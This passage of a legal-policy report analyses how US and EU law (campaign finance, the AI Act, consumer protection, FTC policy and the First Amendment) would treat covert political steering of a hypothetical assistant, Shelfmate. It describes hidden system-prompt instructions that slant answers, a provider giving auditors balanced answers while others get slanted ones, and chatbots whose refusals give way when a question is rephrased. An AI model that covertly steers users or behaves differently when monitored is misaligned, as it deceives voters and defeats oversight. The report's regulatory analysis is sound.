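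The campaign would probably also have to disclose that it paid for the answers. Since March 2023, federal rules have required disclaimers on political committees' communications "placed for a fee" on someone else's website, device, app or advertising platform. A campaign that pays for a line in Shelfmate's system prompt is arguably placing such a communication. But the model writes the words Rosa reads, so the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the rules, would have to decide whether the campaign had placed a communication or only influenced one.

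Other sponsors have more freedom. If a property company paid for the slanted answers without involving the campaign, the answers would need a disclaimer only if they asked for donations or contained "express advocacy". Express advocacy means openly calling for the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate. "Vote for the Civic Party's candidate" would qualify, but a warm description of her record on housing probably wouldn't. Federal law has a stricter rule for adverts that merely mention a candidate shortly before an election, but it applies to broadcasting.

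Federal campaign finance law also generally does not regulate arguments that concern issues rather than candidates, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024) points out. A company could therefore pay Shelfmate to recommend books against rent control without a federal disclaimer, as long as the recommendations didn't mention the candidates. State law or rules on deceptive advertising might still require one.

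The same briefing reports that the FEC decided in September 2024 not to write new rules on AI. The FEC confirmed only that an existing ban on fraudulently misrepresenting other candidates or parties also applies to AI. The ban would cover a campaign that used AI to fake an opponent's statement, but it would not normally cover Shelfmate, which speaks to Rosa under its own name.

### A provider that acts alone

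In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on independent election spending by corporations. If courts treat an assistant's answers as its provider's speech, Shelfmate's owner can favour a candidate as long as it acts independently of her campaign.

The owner may not have to disclose the steering, either. The disclaimer rule covers communications that someone pays to place on another person's platform, but Shelfmate's answers appear in the owner's own app. Independent spenders have to report some of their election spending to the FEC, mostly spending on express advocacy, and a summary can be slanted without containing any.

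Even if Shelfmate told users to vote for the candidate, it's unclear what the owner would have to report. An engineer might add the instruction in ten minutes, but advertising that gave the candidate the same promotion could cost a campaign thousands of dollars. The owner might also claim the law's exemption for news and commentary by media organisations. The FEC hasn't decided whether an assistant qualifies.

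Congress could require more disclosure. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court also upheld rules that make political advertisers identify themselves, because voters have an interest in knowing who is speaking. The Congressional Research Service is less sure that courts would accept a requirement to disclose that an advert was made with AI. A law against covert steering could avoid that problem by requiring the provider to name whoever ordered the slant. That requirement would be closer to what the court has approved, although some courts now examine disclosure laws more strictly.

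### What changes when a campaign is involved

Suppose the owner first asks the candidate's campaign which of her policies Shelfmate should emphasise. Under the Act, any expenditure made "in cooperation, consultation, or concert" with a candidate, or at her request, counts as a contribution to her. An individual could contribute up to $3,500 per election in 2025–26, but a corporation can't contribute anything. On a plain reading of the Act, a tilt that was lawful when the owner acted alone becomes illegal once the campaign helps plan it.

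The FEC's decisions make this less certain. In March 2024, the FEC told a Texas political committee that it could coordinate door-to-door canvassing with federal candidates without making a contribution to them. The FEC's special rule for coordinated communications covers only certain kinds of "public communication", and online messages count only if someone pays to place or promote them on another person's website. A general rule covers other coordinated spending, but the FEC decided that it didn't cover the canvassing.

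Shelfmate's owner could try the same argument. The slanted answers appear in its own app and nobody pays a fee, so they may not be public communications either. The Campaign Legal Center, which sued the FEC in May 2026 to overturn the canvassing decision, argues that the general rule should cover any coordinated spending that the special rule leaves out. If the court agrees, the owner's argument would be much weaker.

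The canvassing decision doesn't directly protect Shelfmate. Others can rely on it only if what they do is "indistinguishable in all its material aspects" from the canvassing it covered, and a chatbot is easy to distinguish from a volunteer on a doorstep. But the decision shows that the FEC may read the coordination rules narrowly even when the coordination is undisputed.

A campaign that hires a consultant to plant web pages has to report what it pays. In a federal race, buying space on sites that chatbots already cite, as the Texas firm Visigent proposed, would also require a disclaimer. Someone acting alone who publishes pages on their own site, without urging a vote for or against a candidate, has few duties under federal campaign finance law. This helps explain how a network like the 37 sites posing as local news could promote congressional candidates without readers learning who ran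 it. The coordination rules would matter if its operator worked with those candidates, but there is no evidence that this happened.

Foreign nationals can't contribute or spend money in federal, state or local elections, so a foreign government couldn't legally pay Shelfmate to favour a candidate. But in 2021 the FEC dismissed a complaint about a foreign-owned company's spending against a Montana ballot measure, on the ground that the federal ban covers only elections of candidates. Some states have their own bans on foreign money in ballot campaigns.

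### The Gmail and Twitter complaints

The FEC has considered whether a technology company makes an illegal contribution when its product seems to favour one side. In October 2020 Twitter stopped users from sharing a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden, whose father was running for president. Republicans complained that this was a corporate contribution to the Biden campaign. The FEC dismissed the complaint in 2021 because it accepted that Twitter had acted for commercial reasons, under its existing policy on hacked material, and not to influence the election.

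In 2022, Republican committees filed an FEC complaint about Gmail, citing a university study which found that its spam filter caught a much larger share of Republican candidates' emails than of Democrats'. The FEC dismissed the complaint in January 2023, finding that Google had credibly explained the filter as a commercial service that protects users from unwanted and harmful email.

Both decisions depended on purpose. Under the Act, something of value is a contribution only if someone provides it to influence an election, so unequal treatment of the parties isn't enough. That reasoning clearly protects a provider whose assistant has an unintended political lean. It would also help a provider with a believable business reason for treating candidates differently, such as fear of a libel suit if its assistant repeats an accusation against one of them.

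It would be much less helpful to an owner who had secretly told Shelfmate to favour a candidate. Twitter and Google could point to general policies that had a use apart from the election, while an instruction to praise one candidate for Congress has no obvious use except to help her win. The owner might say that her policies would be good for business, but that would be a commercial reason for influencing the election rather than a separate purpose. The companies were also restricting messages that other people had written, whereas Shelfmate writes its own.

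Even a clearly political purpose wouldn't make the tilt illegal if the owner acted alone, because corporations may spend independently on elections. Purpose matters most once there is evidence of coordination, which would be hard to find. The FEC dismissed the Twitter and Gmail complaints without a full investigation, relying heavily on the companies' explanations. Anyone could see that Twitter had blocked the story, and Gmail users could check their spam folders, but a voter who suspected Shelfmate might have only a few slanted answers to show.

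### A regulator without a quorum

The FEC may not have been able to act on such a complaint anyway. It needs four of its six commissioners to approve enforcement, and it had had fewer than four since the spring of 2025. On 7 December 2026 it had only two, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). The Senate was due to vote that evening on two Republican nominees who would bring the number to four.

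The gap covered most of the midterm campaign. By December the FEC had more than 300 enforcement cases waiting, and about a third were approaching the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. It also couldn't issue advisory opinions, which companies usually use to find out whether a new practice is legal. A provider therefore couldn't get a binding answer on whether a paid system prompt needs a disclaimer.

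Adding two commissioners would not guarantee a decision from the FEC. It would then have only four members, so every decision would need a unanimous vote, and Greenwood notes that the commission has often split along party lines. The Justice Department can still prosecute knowing and wilful violations, but it would need strong evidence of intent.

### How the scenarios compare

In this table, "settled" means the wording of the law or an existing decision gives a fairly clear answer. "Untested" means the answer depends on a legal interpretation that no court or regulator has confirmed for AI assistants. The answers in the European column are for a local referendum, and those in the American column are for a race for Congress.

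| Scenario | EU political advertising rules | US federal campaign finance law |
|---|---|---|
| A party or campaign pays for slanted answers | Settled: paid political adverts need a label. Untested: whether each answer is a "message" | Settled: the campaign must report the payment. Untested: whether the answers need a disclaimer |
| A publisher pays to promote its political books | Settled: ordinary book advertising is exempt. Untested: when a recommendation is "designed" to influence a vote | Settled: generally not covered if the promotion leaves out candidates and no campaign is involved |
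| The owner slants answers alone | Settled: in-house activity needs no label, but the targeting rules can apply. Untested: whether the answers are exempt as editorial content | Settled: companies may spend independently. Untested: whether an assistant's answers count as the company's speech |
| The owner slants answers with a campaign's help, unpaid | Untested: whether a free favour counts as a service people normally pay for | Settled: a coordinated corporate expenditure is an illegal contribution under the Act. Untested: whether the FEC would apply this to a company's own app |
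| A paid consultant plants web pages | Settled: the consultant must label them. Untested: whether the assistant must repeat the label | Settled: a campaign must report paying the consultant. Untested: who is responsible if the assistant omits a disclaimer |
| A foreign government pays for slanted answers | Settled: illegal in the three months before the vote | Settled: illegal |
| Nobody intended the lean | Settled: not political advertising | Settled: not a contribution |

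## When hidden steering counts as manipulation or deception

If Shelfmate's owner slants its answers while acting alone, most rules on political advertising and campaign finance don't apply. Laws against manipulation and deception seem to fit this case better, because they depend less on who paid. But the European ban on manipulative AI requires significant harm, which slanted answers about one ballot measure would rarely cause. Consumer law covers a secretly sponsored book recommendation far more easily than an unpaid political opinion. In the United States, the First Amendment probably protects the opinion, though not a lie about being neutral.

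### The European ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" under certain conditions. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause someone significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

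A regulator has to establish all of these elements and a plausible causal link between them. The European Commission explained how it interprets them in non-binding guidelines published in February 2025 (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the Commission wants regulators to read the ban narrowly.

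The ban isn't limited to commercial decisions, so it could in principle protect a voter as well as a shopper.

### Whether a hidden tilt is a banned technique

"Subliminal" is a poor description of what Shelfmate does. The Commission's main examples are images that flash by too quickly to notice and sounds too quiet to hear, whereas Rosa can read every word of her answer. The Commission also lists "misdirection", drawing attention to some content so that people overlook the rest. A summary of Measure 4 that dwells on the costs comes close to that, but a court might think the comparison goes too far.

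The term "purposefully manipulative" fits better. The Commission uses it for techniques designed to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. It contrasts these techniques with lawful persuasion, in which people know someone is trying to influence them and can judge the arguments for themselves. The Civic Party's instruction conceals both the attempt to influence voters and its sponsor. Using stored notes to choose a different argument for each voter would strengthen the case for calling it manipulative, since the Commission lists personalised manipulation as an example.

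A "deceptive" technique presents false or misleading information. Shelfmate's answer could be deceptive even if everything in it was true, because the Commission draws on consumer law to interpret the ban, and the EU's Court of Justice has held under that law that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. The guidelines also give the example of an AI system that behaves well during testing and misbehaves afterwards. A provider that recognised auditors' accounts and sent them balanced answers would be doing something similar.

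In the Commission's view, manipulation can break the ban even if nobody intends it, for example when a model picks up manipulative techniques from its training data. But the Commission exempts incidental manipulation as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions against likely harm. Most unintended political lean would probably be exempt, if it counted as manipulation at all.

The same analysis applies to a hidden bias in product recommendations. Recital 29 of the Act protects common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, but only if they comply with the law. A provider that hid a publisher's payment from Rosa would have trouble meeting that condition.

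### Whether small effects can distort behaviour

The Commission requires a substantial effect on behaviour and excludes "minor influence". The tiny average effect in the eight-week basic income experiment seems to be a clear example of minor influence.

However, a small average effect can come from large changes in a few people. If covert remarks shift a vote by one percentage point, one person in a hundred may have switched sides while the other 99 did not change their votes. The Commission normally asks how a technique would affect the average member of the group it targets, but regulators can look at particular individuals when the manipulation is highly tailored. They also don't have to prove that a given percentage of people changed their behaviour. A regulator would do best to define the group narrowly, for example as undecided voters who asked Shelfmate about Measure 4 while filling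 in their ballots.

Evidence of intent would also help, because this element is met if the provider aimed to distort behaviour, even if the regulator can't show that it succeeded. The hidden line in the system prompt would be good evidence of that aim, though the regulator would still have to show that the technique could plausibly work.

The regulator must then show that the tilt impaired Rosa's ability to decide. According to the Commission, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour. Rosa doesn't know that Shelfmate is trying to influence her. But if the answer gives the measure's costs first and then its benefits, she still has most of the facts she needs. The regulator's case would be stronger if Shelfmate had left the benefits out.

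Distortion is easier to show for products, where concealed persuasion led 18 more people in every hundred to choose a sponsored book. An effect of that size is hard to dismiss as minor.

### Whether a lost vote is a significant harm

Harm is the hardest element to prove. The main types in the guidelines are physical, psychological, financial and economic. A reader who spends €7 on a book she wouldn't otherwise have bought has suffered a financial loss, but not a significant one. Even a million such purchases might not be enough, because the Commission considers the number of people affected but also expects the effect on each person to be material.

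Tilted voting advice raises a different difficulty. Rosa loses no money by marking "no" on a ballot. But suppose Measure 4 was a European referendum, the cap would have saved each renter €600 a year, and Shelfmate's tilt defeated the measure. Thousands of renters would then be worse off by an amount that matters to many of them.

To win on that basis, a regulator would have to show that the tilt was reasonably likely to decide the result. By the earlier estimates for Measure 4, the tilt would meet that test only if the vote were very close. A court would also have to treat the defeat of a lawful policy as a harm. Landlords would have gained what the renters lost, and most academic economists doubt that rent caps benefit a city overall. Judges would probably be reluctant to settle the argument over rent caps in a case about a chatbot.

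A better argument is that secretly interfering with a vote is harmful whichever side wins. The Act's purposes include protecting democracy, and the Commission accepts that broader harm to society can add to the harm individuals suffer. But the Commission doesn't make clear whether damage to an election would be enough by itself.

| Element | Hidden tilt on Measure 4 | Hidden tilt towards a sponsored book |
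|---|---|---|
| Banned technique | Probably, if someone ordered and concealed it | Probably, if the payment was secret |
| Material distortion | Doubtful for passing remarks, more plausible for answers to direct questions | Probably |
| Impaired ability to decide | Arguable, and stronger if the answer omits one side | Arguable, since buyers don't know about the payment |
| Significant harm | Probably not, unless the vote is very close or a court accepts harm to democracy | Almost certainly not |

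The European Partnership for Democracy, which campaigns for stronger democratic safeguards, complains in *Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices Under the AI Act* that the Commission's guidelines do not focus directly on elections or give concrete election examples. The criticism is fair, since the Commission explains the ban on manipulation with examples about fitness coaching, music playlists and giving up smoking. It mentions elections only briefly, as one of the sensitive settings where it would be less forgiving of a chatbot's accidental falsehoods.

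An example of tilted voting advice could clarify whether the Commission regards the loss of a free vote as significant harm, though it wouldn't bind the courts. EPD also wants the EU to study real incidents after elections. This might be more useful, because it would give regulators evidence of how tilted advice had affected voters.

### Why consumer law reaches the book

European consumer law has a much lower threshold. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a "transactional decision", such as a purchase, that she wouldn't otherwise take. The European Commission notes that the directive doesn't require significant harm or proof that anybody's behaviour changed.

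If a publisher pays Shelfmate to put its book first and Shelfmate conceals the payment, that is probably enough. The directive also blacklists some practices as always unfair, including search results that don't disclose when someone has paid for a higher ranking. Shelfmate's provider could argue that a conversation isn't a list of search results, but that would be a weak defence for an assistant that searches a catalogue and ranks what it finds.

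American federal law leads to much the same result. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Free Press (2026), an advocacy group, explains that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to show a misrepresentation or omission that is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it could affect their choice. The FTC's guides on endorsements also call for disclosure of payments that would change how people judge a recommendation. These rules clearly cover a sponsored book, even if the sponsor is a political party with no interest in selling books.

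An unpaid opinion about Measure 4 differs from a paid product recommendation because there is no payment to disclose and a vote isn't a purchase. Many informed people may also hold the opinion, which makes it hard to call false.

The owner's own preferences could still mislead a shopper. If he ranks books according to his politics, Rosa may buy one because she thinks Shelfmate chose it on merit. A regulator could call his failure to disclose this a material omission, but would first have to prove what customers reasonably expected, given that booksellers have tastes and few announce them.

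Consumer law can also apply to a voting tilt if the assistant's own marketing is deceptive. If Shelfmate advertises "neutral answers" while following a secret instruction to oppose the cap, the false claim may persuade people to buy a subscription. That deception is about the product rather than the vote. Missouri's attorney general tried a version of this argument in 2025.

### Missouri's letters to four companies

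MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group that monitors technology companies, asked six chatbots to rank the last five US presidents from best to worst "specifically with regard to antisemitism". In the results, published on 26 June 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI put Donald Trump last, Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek put him first, and Microsoft's Copilot wouldn't answer.

Two weeks later, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent letters to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. He argued that the companies presented their chatbots as sources of undistorted fact when the answers were biased. That could break the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, a state law against false advertising and deception. The Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump* calls the letters formal demands, although the one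 to Microsoft asked for "voluntary compliance".

In that letter, Bailey (2025) sensibly asked whether Microsoft had ever had a policy of designing its algorithms to disfavour people because of their politics, and whether it had reason to believe that they did so in practice. The answers could help an investigator looking for covert steering distinguish a deliberate tilt from an unintended one. But Bailey also demanded every document about suppressing or down-ranking any input to produce a "deliberately curated response". Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* observed that this could include nearly all the paperwork on training a language model.

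The evidence was very weak. Bailey's letter threatening Microsoft with legal action said that Copilot had ranked Trump last, but according to the test it cited, Copilot had refused to answer. Bailey's press release named only the other three chatbots as having put Trump last.

Even for the other companies, one question is a poor test of bias, and a ranking of presidents isn't a fact that a chatbot can get right or wrong. Bailey pointed to Trump's decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem and to the Abraham Accords, agreements between Israel and several Arab states. JTA's *Missouri’s top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low* reports that the chatbots had cited the slur "shylock" and the far-right activist Nick Fuentes. People can accept all of these facts and still disagree about how much each one matters.

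Bailey's account of the companies' advertising was also weak. In the Microsoft letter, he summarised what "we're supposed to believe" about chatbots but didn't quote any adverts. Without a specific claim that customers had relied on, he had little basis for a deception case.

He also suggested that biased answers might cost the companies their immunity under Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for much of what their users post. Brown (2025), in *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump*, objected that this misread the law. Section 230 covers material that other people create, and websites don't have to be neutral to be protected. A company that creates the content itself is liable when the content breaks some other law, but an unwelcome opinion about a president doesn't break any law.

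The most serious objection concerned free speech. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials can't use their regulatory powers to coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that this principle applied to Missouri. Bailey could enforce consumer law, but he couldn't threaten to use it to change how a chatbot ranked the president. Bailey had made a similar complaint when Missouri sued the Biden administration for pressuring social networks to remove posts.

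His choice of targets made the threat look partisan. Platformer noted that he hadn't written to xAI, whose chatbot Grok had ranked Trump first and had more recently called itself "MechaHitler".

Missouri never sued, and Bailey has since left office, according to *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* by FIRE, a free-speech group. FIRE believes the letter still pressured OpenAI to revise ChatGPT's answers, but offers no evidence that the company did so. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School told Platformer that winning in court is often not the main purpose of such letters. They can expose embarrassing internal documents, or persuade a company that giving in is easier than fighting.

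### What regulators did next

States have since taken stronger action against AI companies, but mostly over other matters. In June 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI. The reported subjects include advertising and sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users, but not political bias (Goddard, *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*, 2026). Arizona and California have also sued OpenAI for deception over what it told people about safety (Arizona Attorney General, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*; Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

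On 1 July 2026 the US FTC released a draft policy under which secretly steering an AI system towards an ideological goal could count as deception. The commission voted 2–0 to publish the draft and invited comments until the end of the month. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains that the theory covers outputs steered towards undisclosed objectives instead of the ones users request or reasonably expect.

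This comes closer to the owner scenario than anything in campaign finance law, because it requires neither a sponsor nor a campaign. It also doesn't ban the slant. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) accepts that a company may be able to avoid deceiving people by being truthful about its model's aims. Shelfmate's owner could keep opposing rent caps if he told users about it.

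However, a policy statement doesn't create a new offence, and the FTC would still have to prove in court that users had received a misleading impression. BCLP (2026), another law firm, calls such a statement the least binding form of guidance an agency can issue. Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) reports that the draft relies partly on AI companies' own marketing, which has presented their products as tools for finding the best answer. This basis is more solid than Bailey's argument because it starts from claims the companies made. But it could also discourage such claims, since a provider that publishes its scores for even-handedness gives the FTC more to hold it to than one that doesn't.

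The draft has a political purpose of its own. President Trump ordered the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The FTC (2026) used Colorado's AI law as its example, suggesting that the law coerced companies into promoting the state's ideology. Tech Policy Press points out that the original law, since replaced, required protection against algorithmic discrimination and never expressly required ideological bias. But the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supports the FTC's concern that such state laws force companies to alter their speech. A regulator that treats anti-discrimination measures as ideological steering may be a poor judge of which answers are neutral.

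### Whose speech an assistant's answer is

Shelfmate's owner would have a stronger First Amendment defence if courts treated its answers as his speech. FIRE argues that courts should, because engineers and users express themselves through AI much as writers and film directors do through their work. The opposing argument is that no person chose the words, so there may be no speaker to protect.

Courts haven't settled whether political steering by an AI assistant is protected speech. In May 2025, the federal judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's death, declined to hold at that early stage that a companion chatbot's output was speech. The Supreme Court came closer to the question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned social networks. It treated a network's choices about which posts to display under its own content rules as expression, and said a state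 may not interfere with private speech to create a better ideological balance. But it left open whether an algorithm that merely responds to users' behaviour is also expressive.

On that reasoning, deliberate steering may have more protection than an unintended political lean. An owner who tells Shelfmate to argue against rent caps is expressing a view, while a lean that nobody chose is harder to describe as anyone's message. But the owner could use this defence only by admitting that he gave the instruction.

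The First Amendment protects political views, but not lies about the product that expresses them. If Shelfmate tells Rosa that rent caps discourage building, the state can't punish that argument just because officials disagree with it. But if Shelfmate's website promises that "no party pays to influence our answers" and the Civic Party does pay, the promise is an unprotected false statement of fact in an advert.

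The claim "Shelfmate is neutral" is harder to classify. Auditors can't agree on what neutrality means, so a court might dismiss the claim as a vague boast if the lean was unintended. But a secret order to favour one side would make the claim false under almost any definition, and Bailey lacked that kind of evidence.

The most difficult case is an assistant that says nothing about its political slant. The FTC's theory depends partly on implied promises, and most respondents in the London School of Economics survey considered AI-generated information neutral, which supports the view that a reasonable user expects no hidden agenda. But if silence about a political view were deceptive whenever readers assumed neutrality, the government could investigate newspapers and encyclopaedias on the same basis. Courts would probably want evidence beyond a general expectation of neutrality, such as an instruction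 to conceal the slant or to deny it when users ask.

### What disclosure a state can require

In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require businesses to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in their advertising to prevent deception, as long as the requirement isn't too burdensome. A label such as "The publisher paid for this recommendation" easily fits that description, but "This assistant leans left" doesn't, because an assistant's measured political lean depends on who measures it and how.

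A label revealing the owner's instruction would fall somewhere between the two. Whether he gave the instruction is a factual question, but the label would be attached to his own political speech rather than to an ordinary advert. The part of *Citizens United* that upheld disclosure rules would help a state defend the label.

Broader reporting duties are more vulnerable to legal challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social networks report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. AI companies could object in the same way to a law that made them explain their policies on political answers. A law that made them disclose payments and specific instructions to favour a side would probably be easier to defend.

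### The federal purchasing order

The government has more freedom when buying an assistant than when regulating one. On 23 July 2025, two weeks after Bailey's letters, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers must not intentionally put partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

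This rule comes close to banning covert steering. It applies only to intentional judgments, so it doesn't cover unintended bias, and it allows a slant that the user asked for or can easily discover. A vendor can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications, its evaluations or similar documents. The order discourages agencies from demanding the model's weights.

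The White House budget office set out the details that December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The office told agencies to ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or system, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. None of these would necessarily reveal a hidden instruction.

An agency can ask for more if it thinks it needs to, including system prompts, the results of political bias tests, and changes made to satisfy any government other than the US federal one. It can also ask about changes made by a company that resells somebody else's model, which would cover a political instruction added by the owner of an app like Shelfmate. But these disclosures go to the agency, and members of the public who use a government chatbot might never see them.

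Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. Hickok (2026) criticises the arrangement for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a particular problem with covert steering, because the company that fills in the form may also have written the instruction.

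The Brennan Center (2025), which campaigns on civil liberties, objects that the order will promote censorship by withholding contracts from companies that don't share the government's idea of neutrality. The order's wording gives some support to that concern, because it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma and gives no example from the political right. The budget office dropped that phrase when it restated the neutrality rule, which makes the wording more even-handed, but agencies still have to decide what counts as ideological.

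The order doesn't apply to assistants that companies sell to the public, and it gives users no right to sue. Shelfmate's owner would have to comply only if he wanted to sell to a federal agency. The budget office's instructions expire in December 2027 unless the office extends them.

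## Election-integrity duties and the companies' own rules

Most of the rules on advertising and deception depend on who paid for a slanted answer or whether it misled somebody. Two European laws address risks to elections more directly. From December 2027, the AI Act will impose extra duties on AI systems intended to influence votes, but whether they apply will depend largely on how a provider describes its system's purpose. From January 2027, the Digital Services Act will require OpenAI to assess ChatGPT's risks to elections, including unintended ones, although the Act may not cover every conversation. Users also rely on the companies' own promises, only some of which outsiders can check.

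### When an assistant counts as high-risk

Under Annex III, point 8(b) of the AI Act, AI systems count as high-risk if they are meant to influence the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. Such systems are legal, but their providers will have to assess and reduce the risks, make sure the systems work accurately and provide for human oversight.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, limit point 8(b) to systems that are intended to influence an election or people's votes and whose output people are directly exposed to. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the law.

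Direct exposure is the easier condition to apply. Rosa reads Shelfmate's answers, so she is exposed to them. Voters never see the output of software that schedules rallies or predicts which donors will give again, so the Commission doesn't count that software as high-risk. It also excludes a tool that only drafts slogans for party staff to review. If the consultant in the planted scenario used AI to write forty web pages, the writing tool probably wouldn't count as high-risk, even if Shelfmate later repeated the text to Rosa.

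On intention, the Commission says a system must be "directed towards electoral influence, not merely be incidentally capable of it". A general recommender system that includes some political content doesn't qualify, even if it affects people's opinions. This excludes systems whose political lean is unintended, as well as an honest version of Shelfmate that recommends a book on housing.

Where the intention exists, the Commission reads the rule broadly. Local referendums count, so point 8(b) could apply to Measure 4 if Rosa lived in a European city. Influencing turnout also counts, so the rule would cover an assistant designed to remind only opponents of rent caps to vote. Point 8(b) does not require proof that the system changed any votes, so it avoids the main obstacle to using the Act's ban on manipulation, which requires significant harm.

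### Voting advice applications and general chatbots

The Commission's examples show where it would draw the line.

| System | Position under the draft |
|---|---|
| A party's chatbot that tries to persuade voters | High-risk |
| An AI system that matches voters with parties | High-risk |
| An AI system that targets political adverts | High-risk |
| A questionnaire with a fixed scoring formula | Not an AI system, so outside the Act |
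| An election office's neutral information chatbot | Not high-risk |
| A general chatbot with sufficient safeguards | Not high-risk |

The AI Act's treatment of voting advice applications can have the odd result of placing extra duties on the more transparent of two products. The owner of a traditional matching website could change which party Rosa matched with by secretly doubling the weight of the question on parking charges, but the Act wouldn't apply because the site uses a simple formula. An assistant that discussed her views in ordinary language and then applied a published formula would probably be high-risk, since the Commission treats connected components as one system. There is a reason for the difference, which is that a language model can misunderstand what Rosa says before the formula is applied.

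Whether point 8(b) covers a general chatbot depends on the chatbot's safeguards. The Commission gives two examples of a chatbot that would fall outside it. One clearly replies that it can't give voting advice. The other provides only neutral facts, such as how to register or where to find a party's official website. EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) reasonably concludes that a general chatbot without such a safeguard can count as a voting advice tool. EPD welcomes this but complains that the Commission made the point hard to find instead of stating it as a rule. It wants the final guidelines to say which safeguards are enough.

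That would help, because chatbots often refuse at first and then answer, as Claude did when Mia Taylor asked about the Los Angeles mayoral race and ChatGPT did when Chris Johnson asked about Georgia's primary.

A provider can't solve this with a sentence in its terms of service. The European Commission says that ruling out high-risk uses on paper isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. It doesn't specify how many times an assistant must refuse when a user keeps asking, but a provider could hardly claim that its safeguard was sufficient if the assistant named a candidate as soon as the user rephrased the question.

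An assistant could also refuse to recommend a vote and still slant its explanations. The Commission joins its two examples with "or", so Shelfmate might appear safe because it refuses to tell Rosa how to vote on Measure 4, even though it always explains the costs first. The better reading is that a slanted explanation also fails the test, since the safeguards are meant to stop the system from influencing the election. The final guidelines could settle this by requiring both a refusal to recommend and neutral information.

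### A purpose that nobody declares

Point 8(b) works well for a party that openly builds a chatbot to win votes, but badly for covert steering. This is because the Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation.

In the owner scenario, Shelfmate's website describes an assistant for books and general questions. The only evidence of a political purpose is one line in the system prompt. On a literal reading of the definition, that line doesn't affect the classification because the owner hasn't told anyone about it, so he would avoid the duties by concealing the political purpose that should trigger them.

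A regulator who found the line could reasonably reply that the Commission says point 8(b) is about a system's "underlying objectives", and that a standing instruction to the model is good evidence of those. The regulator could also argue that the system prompt belongs in the technical documentation, so leaving it out can't help the owner. But the Commission also says the decisive factor is the purpose "as specified by the provider", and a court would have to decide which statement matters more.

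The regulator might not need the line. Under the draft, a system that its provider presents as useful for almost anything is high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. This applies particularly where those uses are feasible and easy to foresee. Shelfmate answers general questions and can read a photograph of a ballot, so it could count as high-risk just because its owner never ruled out voting advice.

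But this route catches careless providers more reliably than dishonest ones. An owner who wanted to keep steering could make Shelfmate refuse direct requests for voting advice, and he could describe that limit in all his materials while he went on slanting the explanations. He would also make the initial classification himself, and the national authorities supervising him would have little reason to look more closely unless an audit or an employee alerted them.

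If Shelfmate runs on another company's model, that company isn't automatically responsible for a political instruction that Shelfmate added. The responsibility may stay with Shelfmate's owner, because someone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

EPD also asks the Commission to cover recommender systems specifically tuned to promote or suppress electoral content. That would include a version of Shelfmate that listed books opposing rent control first to influence the vote, though investigators would still have to discover the tuning.

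The Commission calls the AI Act a product-safety law for systems that people use legitimately, and doesn't present point 8(b) as a way to stop secret interference. For manipulation, it refers to the rules on political advertising and the Digital Services Act. Those rules leave a gap when an owner acts alone, because he probably doesn't have to label his own political messages, and the Digital Services Act's strictest duties apply only to very large services.

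### The delay to December 2027

The rules for systems listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

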